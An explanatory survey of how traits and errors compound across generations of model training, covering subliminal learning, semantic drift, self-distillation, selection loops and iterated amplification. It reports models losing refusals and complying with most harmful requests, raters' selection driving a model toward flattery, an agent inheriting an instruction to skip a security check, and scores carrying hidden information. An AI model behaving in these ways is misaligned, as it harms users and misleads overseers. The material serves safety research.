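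The student may also acquire a closely related trait instead of the teacher's own, and a test for the teacher's trait alone would miss this. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's, and in 508 cases a closely related one did.

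### An owl preference over ten generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended subliminal learning from one step to ten. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that named the owl, then had this teacher write 30,000 continuations of random number sequences. They kept only the continuations made up of digits, spaces and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. That copy wrote the numbers for the next generation, and so on, so only the first teacher trained on text about owls.

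The team ran three such chains and tested every model in two ways. They asked 20 questions that called for a choice of animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. They also measured how far the model's internal vectors had moved from the base model's in the direction typical of an owl-loving teacher:

$$\text{score}=\hat v\cdot\big(h_{\text{model}}-h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

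Here *h* is the vector at the end of a question, and $\hat v$ is a direction of length 1. For each chain, Vo and colleagues computed this direction from the teachers of the other two chains, so that a chain's own teacher could not influence its score.

| Measure | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 10, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% | 0% |
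| Internal score, relative to the teacher | 1 | 0.71–0.80 | 0.56–0.58 | 0.26–0.29 |

The untrained base model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The first step kept 55.6% of the previous rate of owl mentions, while the average step kept 86% between generations one and five and 93% between five and ten. A developer who tested only the first step would have greatly overestimated the loss, because at that rate only about 0.3% of answers would have mentioned owls by the tenth generation. The first step is unusual because its teacher learned from text about owls, while all later teachers learned from numbers.

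The internal score declined even more slowly. After the first generation it closely followed a power law, falling in proportion to $k^{-0.11}$, where *k* is the generation. A curve fitted to the first seven generations predicted 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 for the next three, and the measured values were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. Under this law, doubling the chain's length lowers the score by about 7%, and the score would be 0.45 after 100 generations. But if it fell by a constant 1.5% per generation, close to the average over the last five, it would be about 0.15. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would eventually vanish or settle at some level above zero.

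The choice of chains also made the trait more likely to survive. Vo and colleagues compared eight teachers whose training differed only in the random seed. All eight mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Of the three seeds used for the chains, the team had fixed one in advance and chose the other two because much of their output passed. In a separate chain, the teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers, so its student had little to learn from and the trait disappeared. The decay rates come from three selected chains, so they are not an estimate for a typical one.

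### A trait that the answers do not show

All the students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues removed it, none of the 180 answers from the three tenth-generation models mentioned owls, although the internal score stayed positive on every question. When a prompt told the models they were ChatGPT, three of 180 answers mentioned owls. With the default prompt removed, the teachers still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of answers, so counting mentions still worked as a measure in that setting.

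To test whether the internal signal could affect behaviour, the team computed the average difference between a tenth-generation student's vectors and the base model's. They then scaled this difference up and added it to the base model's vectors as it wrote. At the highest strength tested, the base model mentioned owls in 21% of answers with the default prompt and 19% with no prompt. The same procedure with models from the failed chain, or from a chain that never had the trait, produced no mentions of owls. The students had therefore kept a direction that could produce the behaviour, even in a setting where they did not show it.

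The steering test is strong evidence that the direction is sufficient to produce owl answers, but it doesn't show that the students' own owl answers depend on it. The added vector was also very large, at 93% of the average length of the model's own vector at that layer. A positive internal score isn't conclusive by itself, because a decoy direction unrelated to owls also gave positive scores, but the steering test and the control chains make the case much stronger.

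Behaviour can respond very unevenly to an internal change, so a gap between the two measures doesn't require a hidden mechanism. Suppose the log-odds of mentioning an owl are −8 in the base model and the teacher's training raises them by 12, which takes the rate from 0.03% to 98%. A student with 57.5% of that shift would mention owls in 25% of answers, and one with 27% of it would do so in 0.8%. At that lower rate, a sample of 180 answers would contain no mention of owls about a fifth of the time.

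A developer who sees no bad behaviour under one system prompt therefore has only weak evidence that a trait is gone. Testing under the prompt used in training takes little effort and would have revealed the owl trait. Internal tests can add evidence, but the most specific score in this study required the original teachers, which a developer looking for an unknown trait would not have. Steering with the student's own difference from the base model does not require the teachers.

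### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Vo and colleagues trained their models with *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. This method leaves a model's original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small correction:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrices B and A are narrow, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* limits its complexity. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million weights, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000.

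Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on this restriction. In Qwen2.5-7B, students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% for the base model. The best rank differed between animals, and the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the system prompt. Without it, the rank-32 student named wolves in only 13% of answers, much like the owl chains. For cats and eagles, applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the effect.

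*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports the same loss under full fine-tuning but explains it differently. The researchers found that the owl prompt acts much like adding a vector to the teacher's internal state, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. When they cancelled this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, the trait almost completely failed to transfer. Under full fine-tuning, students of a steered teacher still acquired its vector, but more weakly and less consistently. On this account, the transfer still happens under full fine-tuning but is too weak to change the student's answers.

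Both groups therefore agree on what happens to the behaviour of the open models they tested. The digit experiments trained all of the students' weights, so they show that low rank isn't necessary in general. Cloud and colleagues obtained their strongest results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose, so those results cannot show whether language models need low rank. This matters for long chains because a vector too weak to affect one student's answers might still reach the next generation, and Vo and colleagues tested only chains trained with LoRA.

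Subliminal learning has been replicated, but its strength varies by model and trait. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) found it clearly in Qwen, less strongly in Gemma and hardly at all in Ministral, using rank-8 LoRA throughout. In Qwen, training a student on number lists from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump raised the student's mentions of Trump from 0.06% to 78%, but lists from teachers that loved dogs, tigers or elephants made the student less likely to name those animals. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though usually less strongly than numbers.

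The results for Llama 3.1 conflict. Nief and colleagues found no effect, but the steering-vector study reported one. Zhao and Zhong also found transfer in Llama 3.1 by measuring changes in the probability of each possible answer, a method that can detect shifts too small to change which answer the model gives.

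## Self-training loops that shift meaning in one direction

In the owl chains, only the first teacher learned from text about owls, and the preference faded because nothing renewed it. In some self-training loops, every round adds a small push in the same direction, and the next round starts from the state that the push produced. If the push is *b* and the error growth factor is *L*, the drift after round *k* is

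$$d_k=L\,d_{k-1}+b$$

In these loops, every error points the same way, so the total drift reaches the basic bound for chains. An ambiguous word, a reward, a phrase added to a prompt, or the preferences of whoever selects the training data can push the errors in that direction.

### How one ambiguous word takes over a category

Researchers met this problem long before large language models, in programs that learned word categories from a few examples. *Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping* (Riloff, 1999) presented a program that needed only plain text and a handful of *seed words* for each category. The program looked for contexts in which the seeds occurred, such as "her sister X", and added other words from the same contexts to the category. It then used the longer list to find new contexts, and repeated the process. Researchers call this method *bootstrapping*.

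Curran, Murphy and Scholz (2007) named the typical failure of a program that expands a word list from its own output *semantic drift*. An ambiguous or wrong word enters the list and brings in contexts of its own, which move the category towards another meaning. *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity* (McIntosh and Curran, 2009) gives the example of a list of women's first names, which can turn into a list of flowers once the program adds Iris and Rose.

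Suppose a program collects women's names from gardening magazines, which contain few phrases used only for people. It starts with Mary, Patricia, Linda, Barbara and Elizabeth. In each round, it takes the unused context that matches the most words on its list and adds three new words from that context.

| Round | New context | Listed words it matches | Words it adds | Wrong words on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
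| 1 | her sister X | 5 | Susan, Helen, Rose | 0 of 8 |
| 2 | the scent of X | 1 | lavender, honeysuckle, thyme | 3 of 11 |
| 3 | water the X | 4 | mint, parsley, chives | 6 of 14 |
| 4 | plant X in May | 7 | leeks, beans, lettuce | 9 of 17 |

Rose is a correct member, so the list contains no error after the first round. From the second round on, the program's evidence seems to get stronger, because each new context matches more listed words than the one before. By the fourth round, most of the list is wrong and the category has shifted from flowers to vegetables. Deleting Rose at that point would hardly help, since the other plants now support one another.

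The starting words, or seeds, can matter a great deal even when all of them are correct. McIntosh and Curran ran two bootstrapping programs with ten random sets of correct seeds for each of ten medical categories. They measured *precision*, the share of added words that belong to the category. For the first 100 words, average precision ranged from 79% to 94% with one program and from 58% to 79% with the other.

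### Mutually exclusive categories

Curran and colleagues proposed making categories compete, a procedure Murphy and Curran describe in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*. The program builds all its lists in parallel. In each round, it finds candidate contexts for every category and drops any that turn up for more than one. It then filters candidate words the same way. In the gardening example, "the scent of X" would also be a candidate context for a plant category that started with tulips and lavender. The program would therefore drop this context from both categories, and Rose could no longer lead to thyme.

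This method reached 78% accuracy on proper names in web text, measured over the first 50 words per category. Murphy and Curran also tested *stop categories*, used only to catch words that would otherwise cause drift. These raised average accuracy from 69% to 75%.

The method wrongly assumes that every word has one meaning. "French" is both a nationality and a language, and the program discards many good contexts because of such overlaps. An ambiguous word can also end up in a category just because it was added there first. The method worked well for narrow categories such as animals and poorly for broad ones such as cognition. A category can also still drift towards any meaning for which the developer has not set up a competing category.

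In earlier programs, only the highest-ranking contexts of the current round selected new words, so general contexts gradually replaced the precise early ones. *Weighted Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping for Domain Independent Lexicon and Template Acquisition*, by McIntosh and Curran, describes a later version in which every context the program has ever chosen keeps its influence, much as accumulating data preserves the influence of the original data. This version, which also ranks words in a new way, outperformed the older ones.

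It still drifted on long lists, so the two researchers added a filter. For each candidate word *t*, the filter compares its similarity to the first 100 words on the list with its similarity to the last five:

$$\text{drift}(t)=\frac{\text{similarity to the first 100 words}}{\text{similarity to the last 5 words}}$$

The program discards the word if this ratio is below 0.2. McIntosh and Curran applied the filter either to the finished list or during the loop, before a word could join the list.

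| Words added | Precision without filter | Filter after the loop | Filter inside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 90.3% | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| 401–600 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 801–1,000 | 62.0% | 62.1% | 79.3% |

Filtering the finished list removed many wrong words, but others took their places. Filtering inside the loop also kept out the words that the discarded ones would have brought in. The 17-point difference in the last row is unusually direct evidence of compounding, because the two filters use the same rule and differ only in whether a discarded word can influence later rounds. The gains were largest where drift was worst. Among the last 200 words, precision rose from 41.5% to 87.5% for antibodies and from 33% to 92% for mutations.

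### NELL's falling precision

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, ran a much larger loop of this kind. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) reports on its first 67 days. NELL started with 10 to 15 examples for each of 123 categories, such as cities and baked goods, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team. It read web pages, added new facts to its store of beliefs, and retrained itself on the enlarged store.

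| Iterations | New beliefs (rounded) | Share of them that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 22 | 89,000 | 90% |
| 23 to 44 | 78,000 | 71% |
| 45 to 66 | 76,000 | 57% |

Each estimate comes from 100 beliefs that people checked, so it could be off by several points, but the overall decline is much too large to be chance. Carlson and colleagues say it happened because NELL found the easiest facts first and because its mistakes led it to make more. We can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

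One error illustrates the second effect. NELL had correctly classified cookies as a baked good. From web pages about browser settings, it then learned "X are enabled in" as a context for baked goods, which led it to "persistent cookies". Another component, which classifies phrases by their form, had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" tend to be baked goods, so it also put persistent cookies in that category. Because two components supported the classification, NELL accepted it.

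The designers had wanted components that make independent errors, because independent components rarely agree on a wrong answer. Here both components had learned from the same belief about cookies. NELL's confidence formula has a similar weakness. If *c* accepted contexts point to a new member, NELL gives it the probability

$$1-0.5^{c}$$

and it accepts a candidate from a single component when this exceeds 0.9. Four contexts are enough, as they give 0.94. The formula treats each context as if it were wrong half the time, independently of the others, but contexts that the program learned from one ambiguous word tend to be wrong together. This version of NELL also never withdrew a belief once it had accepted it.

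Drift varied widely between categories. In each of the three periods, all the record labels that people checked were correct. Precision for card games fell from 40% to 20% and then to zero, mostly because of spam from online casinos, while the number of new "card games" grew from 584 to 2,472. A developer who looks only at average precision would not see which categories need no correction and which have failed completely.

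NELL already used mutually exclusive categories and checked types, so that only an athlete could be the first argument of "plays for team". Mitchell (2010), one of NELL's developers, compared learning with and without such links between categories, relations and sources. After ten iterations, category precision was 41% for a program that learned from sentences alone, 59% for one that learned from web page layout alone, and 90% for the linked system. These checks reduce drift, but NELL's precision still fell to 57% while they were running.

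Carlson and colleagues planned to add 10 to 15 minutes of human supervision a day. In the first 67 days, people had reviewed only the inference rules that NELL proposed. Reviewers could use the time better by judging contexts, since a person can see in seconds that "X are enabled in" has little to do with baking, and rejecting that context blocks every word it would have added.

### Language drift between agents

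Models that train by communicating with each other can also drift. Suppose one model translates French into English, another translates that English into German, and training rewards the pair only for good German translations. The intermediate English can then change without lowering the reward, as long as both models change together. If the French–English model starts translating "chien" (dog) as "cat" and the English–German model learns to translate "cat" as "Hund" (dog), the German is still correct. Each round of training adapts the models to each other's latest usage, and human English influences them less and less. Researchers call this *language drift*.

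In 2020, Lu, Singhal and colleagues tested a remedy called *seeded iterated learning* on this translation game. They started with models trained on human language. In each round, they copied the current model and trained the copy on the task. The copy then wrote examples, and the original learned from these for a limited time. The models' English stayed closer to human usage than it did with ordinary training, and the models also did better at the task.

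A likely reason is that a short period of imitation passes on regular habits more easily than odd ones. This fits Griffiths and Kalish's theory that chains of learners move towards the learners' prior expectations. Here those expectations came largely from human text, so the same tendency that can erase an unusual concept helped preserve ordinary English.

### Refusals that weaken during self-distillation

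Developers use self-distillation to build the effect of instructions or feedback permanently into a model. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found a self-distillation loop in which models gradually stopped refusing harmful requests. The same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher receives a request with a short phrase added. The student receives only the request and is trained to match the teacher's token probabilities, so it comes to answer as if the phrase were there. The updated model then becomes the teacher and receives the phrase again.

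The researchers trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and Qwen3, on a small set of harmful requests. Initially, both models refused or safely answered every request. The added phrase was harmless, either a word of praise or a remark about liking an animal.

They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe requests, and measured compliance as the share of requests that a judge model classified as answered. When the added phrase was praise and was present while the model wrote its practice answers, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. When the model wrote its practice answers without the phrase, compliance rose less, to between 47% and 57%. Compliance also rose sharply on a second benchmark.

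The models kept their performance in mathematics and in following instructions, so tests of ability would not have revealed the change. With the control phrase "Do not help with my request", harmful answers became less common or stayed at about the original level. Whether repeated self-distillation weakens refusals therefore depends on the phrase.

A more realistic version replaced the fixed phrase with feedback from a smaller model playing the user. This simulated user was either enthusiastic or practical, had instructions to accept refusals, and did not pressure the model to comply. At first, it praised the model for refusing. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%.

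The effect was stronger in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) became slightly less compliant, while the largest (32 billion) became 64 points more compliant on SORRY-Bench. Small models already complied more often, which left less room for an increase. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that larger models respond more strongly to added context, so the teacher differs more from the student and training shifts the student further.

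They suggest that the phrase slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, and that repeated training enlarges this change. The trained models differed from the original mainly in those tokens, which fits this idea. Earlier research found that safety training also acts mostly on the first few tokens. If an answer doesn't open with a refusal, the rest of it is much more likely to comply. The control phrase presumably makes an opening refusal more likely instead.

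For example, suppose a model complies with a certain request 0.25% of the time, and each round of self-training raises the log-odds of compliance by 0.5. After one round, the rate is 0.4%, and few tests would detect the difference. After ten rounds it is 27%, and after twenty it is 98%.

This explanation is incomplete, because merely adding the harmless phrases to requests made the original models comply no more often, and sometimes less often. A phrase may therefore push the first tokens in a direction that leads to compliance only after the model has changed. Whether or not this is right, testing the phrase on the original model would have given no warning.

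Cloud and colleagues found that teacher models can pass on a trait through unrelated data, but their teachers already had the trait. In this loop, the starting model's answers to the training requests and the added phrase were both harmless, and the behaviour appeared only as the rounds went on.

The size of the effect should be interpreted cautiously. The highest figures come from the point in training where harmful compliance peaked, after the researchers excluded models that produced too much nonsense. With further training, the answers eventually degenerated. The teacher also changed after every small update, so a round here is far shorter than a generation in which a developer trains a whole new model.

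Randomly generated harmless requests did not weaken refusals, although the team found some harmless requests that did. Adding random harmless requests to the harmful ones did not prevent the weakening. The study covers two model families and sizes up to 32 billion parameters. It does not establish which properties of the feedback matter, or whether refusals would also weaken if a developer used the method to improve a skill such as programming.

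### When people or models choose what to keep

In many loops, someone selects the outputs that the next model will learn from. Users share the pictures they like, or a developer keeps the answers that a scoring model rates highly. Selection then provides the push. If $p_t(x)$ is the share of output *x* in round *t*, and $w(x)$ is the chance that the selector keeps it, a model that learns the selected data perfectly has

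$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_t(x)\,w(x)}{\sum_y p_t(y)\,w(y)}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the ratio between two kinds of output by the same factor, the ratio of their chances of being kept.

Suppose people ask a model for feedback on their work. At first, 60% of its replies are honest and tactful, 30% are vague and 10% are flattering. Raters keep 50% of the honest replies, 40% of the vague ones and 55% of the flattering ones. They rightly prefer honest replies to vague ones, but they slightly prefer flattering replies to honest ones.

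| Round | Honest | Vague | Flattering | Replies that raters keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 47.5% |
| 6 | 70% | 9% | 21% | 50.1% |
| 20 | 47% | 0.3% | 53% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 54.8% |

For the first six rounds, selection works as the developer intends, making honest replies more common and vague ones less common. Honest replies then start to decline, but the raters' approval rises throughout. A developer who tracked only approval would see steady improvement while the model learned to flatter. Pu and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a self-improving system's acceptance scores rose while the externally measured correctness of its work fell.

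Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues analysed such loops in 2024. They assume that a person chooses among several outputs with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the person's score for output *x*. With many outputs to choose from, $e^{r(x)}$ replaces $w(x)$ in the formula above. They prove that the average score rises and the differences in score among the model's outputs shrink to zero, so the model ends up producing only what the person likes best. In experiments with small photographs, where a model did the scoring, repeated selection also amplified that model's biases.

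Fresh data limits how far selection can shift a model's replies. In the example, if 10% of each round's training data had the original mix of replies, flattery would settle at about 38% instead of taking over. The preference training in Roe and colleagues' experiments was an extreme form of selection, because the newer model's reply was always the preferred one.

Often more than one party selects the outputs used for training. *The Alignment Game*, which Falahati and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, describes a loop in which the model's owner filters its outputs and the public then chooses which to share. In a simplified version, the owner's and the public's weights multiply. If the public's preference multiplies the ratio of flattering to honest replies by 1.1 in every round, and the owner's filter lets flattery through 90% as often as honesty, the combined factor is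 0.99 and flattery slowly declines. At 95%, the factor is 1.045 and the ratio doubles about every 16 rounds. A small change in how strict the owner is can therefore reverse the long-run result.

Falahati and colleagues prove that repeated selection of the kind they study cannot simultaneously keep the outputs diverse, give both selectors equal influence and make the result independent of the starting model. If the result depends on the starting model, an early bias can persist after both selectors have improved.

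Correcting a selector may not undo what it has already selected. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a faulty benchmark led a self-improving agent to adopt an instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and still wrote insecure code after further rounds on a clean benchmark. In the formula, a benchmark that doesn't test for skipping the check gives secure and insecure code the same weight, so it doesn't change the ratio that the faulty benchmark produced.

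### Measuring drift from the starting model

A developer can try to stop a loop before it has moved too far. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a system that compares each new answer with the starting model's answer. Its Goal Drift Index combines four differences:

$$\text{GDI}=0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}}+0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}+0.21\,\Delta_{\text{format}}+0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}$$

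The first term compares vectors that represent the two answers. The second measures how the overall spread of recent answers has changed. The researchers chose the weights and a threshold of 0.44 using examples in which people had judged whether an answer had drifted substantially.

The loop is supposed to stop when the index exceeds the threshold, when an answer breaks all of its explicit constraints, or when quality seems likely to drop or has stopped improving. Otherwise it ends after 20 cycles. If an answer breaks only some constraints, the next prompt lists the violations and asks the model to correct them.

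Sahoo and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks.

| Task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Average drift rose in the first few cycles and then levelled off, but drift kept rising in 68 of the 189 tasks. Truthfulness improved least and drifted most. Of the 170 truthfulness violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were cases of overconfidence. Rules that a program can check were easier to maintain than truthfulness.

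These results don't show that the safeguards worked, because Sahoo and colleagues report no run without them. They expect that such a loop would drift more. They also describe the improvement as coming from new prompts built from feedback, so the loop resembles repeated rewriting more than retraining a model.

Some of the figures also conflict. The share of tasks that converged is 91.5% in one place and 27.5% in another. The total of 3,780 cycles works out to exactly 20 per task, yet most tasks supposedly met a stopping rule after about eight cycles, so it is unclear how often the rules stopped a task.

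The index can miss important changes. Its meaning term is half of one minus the cosine between the two vectors, so it is only 0.5 when the vectors are at right angles, which adds 0.19 to the index. If the answer also shares no words with the original, the total is 0.31, still well below 0.44 unless the answer's format or the spread of answers changes too. Changing only "safe" to "unsafe" would barely raise the index. The index also counts it as drift when the model completely rewrites a wrong answer and corrects it.

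Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index cannot detect faults already present in the starting model and might miss a system that tries to evade detection. The index also covers only the tasks on which a developer computes it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models kept their mathematical ability while their refusals disappeared, so an index based on mathematics and programming might have stayed low throughout. To catch that change, a developer would have to include requests that the original model refused and count how many each later version still refuses.

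## Passing human judgement on through iterated distillation

The original model learned what to refuse from people, and that step introduces errors too. A developer who checks only how many of the original model's refusals survive will miss these errors, because the check treats those refusals as correct. Some alignment proposals deliberately use a long chain of models to extend human judgement to questions that no person could answer alone.

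### From people to the first model

People pass a concept to a model through labels, comparisons or written principles, and none of these settles every case. Suppose raters read 1,000 replies to people who asked for feedback on their work, and correctly label each reply as flattery or not. Two rules fit all the labels. Under the merit rule, a reply is flattery if it praises the work more than the work deserves. Under the rater rule, it is flattery if it praises the work more than a rater would think it deserves. The rules give the same labels here because the raters understood all the work they saw. But if a user submits a proof with a gap that the model detects and a rater would miss, the reply "Your proof is complete" is flattery under the merit rule but not under the rater rule.

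Another 10,000 labels of the same kind would not help, because both rules predict them correctly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) call a model that fails this way a "human simulator", since it predicts what a person would say instead of giving its own best answer.

Many different rules can fit the same labels. If ten yes-or-no features describe a reply, there are 1,024 kinds of reply. If each kind can get one of two labels and 1,000 kinds are labelled, 24 remain unlabelled, and about 16.8 million rules agree with every label. Which rule the model learns depends on its design, its training method and what it learned before, much as the prior determines the outcome in a chain of Bayesian learners.

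Comparisons leave a different gap, because they rank replies without measuring how much better one is than another. Raters may prefer tactful honesty to blunt honesty, and blunt honesty to flattery, without settling whether a brutal but honest reply is better than a slightly flattering one. Inferring people's values from their behaviour is no easier. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) that nobody observes people's true preferences, so the data cannot show which model of how choices relate to those preferences is right.

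Written principles can cover cases that no rater has seen, especially if they give reasons, as Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 does. If such a document says that flattery is bad because it gives people a false picture of their work, that reason supports the merit rule in the case of the faulty proof. But a model also has to learn from examples what counts as a false picture, and no document can specify in advance how to weigh every pair of conflicting reasons. Claude fills these gaps itself when it writes training examples for its successors.

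### Information hidden under a human label

A model can match people's labels and still use them to carry other information. *Concept bottleneck models*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first estimate concepts that people have named, such as a spotted wing, and then decide from those estimates alone. The design is meant to let people see what a decision depends on.

If a developer trains both parts together, the first part can encode information in the estimates that their names don't describe. Suppose the first part scores replies for flattery, and anything above 0.5 counts as flattering. It could give 0.91 to flattery about essays and 0.97 to flattery about computer code. A person would interpret both scores as "flattering", but the second part could use the difference to identify the topic.

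In experiments with bird photographs, models whose two parts were trained together named the species correctly about 70% of the time, compared with about 40% for models that learned to estimate concepts only from human labels. When human labels replaced the estimates, accuracy fell to about 15% for the first kind of model and 30% for the second. The extra information tended to be in concepts whose labels rarely varied. Models that started from the same pretrained network also encoded it so similarly that one could use another's estimates, but models with no shared starting point could not use each other's.

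A successor that trains on such scores can learn the hidden information along with the concept. Rounding the scores to yes or no before passing them on would remove much of the hidden information, but also the fine gradations that make a teacher's probabilities more informative than plain labels.

### A person and many copies of a model

Human labels are reliable only for cases that people can judge. Paul Christiano's *iterated distillation and amplification* is an attempt to extend human judgement to harder ones. It works as follows:

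1. A model learns to answer questions by imitating a person, H.
2. H takes a harder question, splits it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the model, and combines the answers. This step is called amplification.
3. A new model learns to give the group's answer directly, without the subquestions. This is distillation.
4. H works with copies of the new model on harder questions still, and the process repeats.

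*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes one round as

$$A_{n+1}=\text{Distil}\big(\text{Amplify}(H,A_n)\big)$$

where $A_n$ is the model after round *n*. Suppose H has to decide whether a review of a 300-page report is flattering. One copy could list every claim the review makes, others could check each claim against the report, and another could look for faults that the review leaves out. H then weighs the answers.

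The group that a model imitates grows quickly. If $A_0$ imitates one person and H always consults two copies of the previous model, $A_1$ imitates a group of three people, $A_2$ a group of seven and $A_{10}$ a group of 2,047. With five copies, $A_{10}$ imitates a group of about 12 million.

Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares the method with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. It used a network to guide a search for good moves, trained the network to predict the result of the search, and repeated both steps. But Go's fixed rules for who has won correct the network from outside the loop. Christiano and colleagues say their method has no such external objective. Its only standard is how H splits questions and combines answers, so H is the only source of fresh data in the chain.

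The idealised limit of the process is *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine gives exactly the answer that this person would give with the help of the same machine. This creates an endless tree of people consulting each other. In 2016, Christiano considered HCH the best available way to define "a human's enlightened judgment", though he saw plenty of problems with it.

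Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that imitation leads to HCH only if the model predicts perfectly on all possible inputs, which would require infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Any real model falls short of HCH, and HCH itself may not reach the right answer. A developer needs to know which gap is larger because the two need different fixes.

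### Errors of decomposition and errors of imitation

HCH can be wrong even if every imitation in it is perfect. Suppose H splits the review into sentences and asks whether each one is accurate. Every sentence of praise is true, so every copy correctly answers yes, and H concludes that the review isn't flattering. But the review never mentions that the report's main experiment failed. The fault lies in how H split the question, so better copies would not help. People may also apply some concepts, such as tact, by a feel for the whole situation that they cannot break into parts. Hubinger raises a similar doubt about flashes of insight.

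Imitation errors grow because one answer depends on many others. Suppose each copy fails on 0.1% of questions, H asks ten subquestions each time, and one bad answer spoils the result. If failures are independent, the group fails on 1% of questions after one round of amplification, 9.5% after two and 63% after three, even if distillation adds no errors. While the error rate is small, each round of amplification multiplies it by about ten.

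Christiano and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on five artificial tasks, with a fixed algorithm in place of the human. In one task, the model received a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and had to compute where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. The algorithm split the problem in half, so to apply the rule 40 times, it used a copy of the model to apply it 20 times, then used a copy again to apply it 20 more times to the result. It could always look up the result of a single application.

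The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Generating its own training data roughly doubled the computation per question.

Errors built up slightly with depth. At each depth, the group was a little less accurate than the model was one level down, because the group needed several correct answers from that level. The model, in turn, was always a little less accurate than the group it imitated. These losses had to be small because, with two subquestions per question, an imitation error of 1% at each level could produce a failure rate of up to 31% at the fifth level, which covers 32 to 63 applications.

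The experiment limited errors because the algorithm never split a question badly and got true facts at every level by looking up single applications. On some tasks it could also return a question mark when the copies' answers contradicted each other. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can split up real questions, or whether a model could learn to do it from them.

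### Voting among copies

In 2016, Christiano gave the name *reliability amplification* to the problem of combining several fairly reliable copies into a more reliable group. In the simplest version, three copies answer the same question and the majority wins. If each copy fails independently with probability *e*, the majority fails when exactly two copies fail or all three do:

$$3e^2(1-e)+e^3=3e^2-2e^3$$

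A majority vote reduces a failure rate of 0.10 to 0.028. Suppose a new model learns from the majority's answers after each vote, and each distillation adds 0.02 to the failure rate. Starting at 0.10, the rate falls to 0.048, 0.027 and 0.022, then settles near 0.021. Almost all of the remaining failure rate comes from the latest distillation, because the vote removes nearly all earlier errors. If the starting rate were above about 0.46, the rate would rise with every round.

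The step that counts the votes can fail too. Evans and Schulman (2003) repeat a result by John von Neumann about circuits made of unreliable parts. If the component that takes the majority errs with probability one sixth or more, its output is wrong more often than its inputs, as long as the inputs are wrong less than half the time.

Voting also has to offset the growth in failures from amplification. If each answer again depends on ten subquestions, and three such groups vote, the failure rate stays low only if distillation adds less than about 0.09 percentage points per round. Adding 2 points per round, which was harmless in the simpler example, would ruin this chain within a few rounds. Christiano is optimistic because voting cuts a small failure rate to a level proportional to its square, while amplification only multiplies it by a constant, so the two steps together lower the rate once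 it is small enough. This is correct, but it requires each distillation to add very few failures.

Christiano also explained why voting is harder for judgement than for arithmetic. Many questions have several good answers, so three reliable copies may all disagree and have to negotiate. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others could win the argument.

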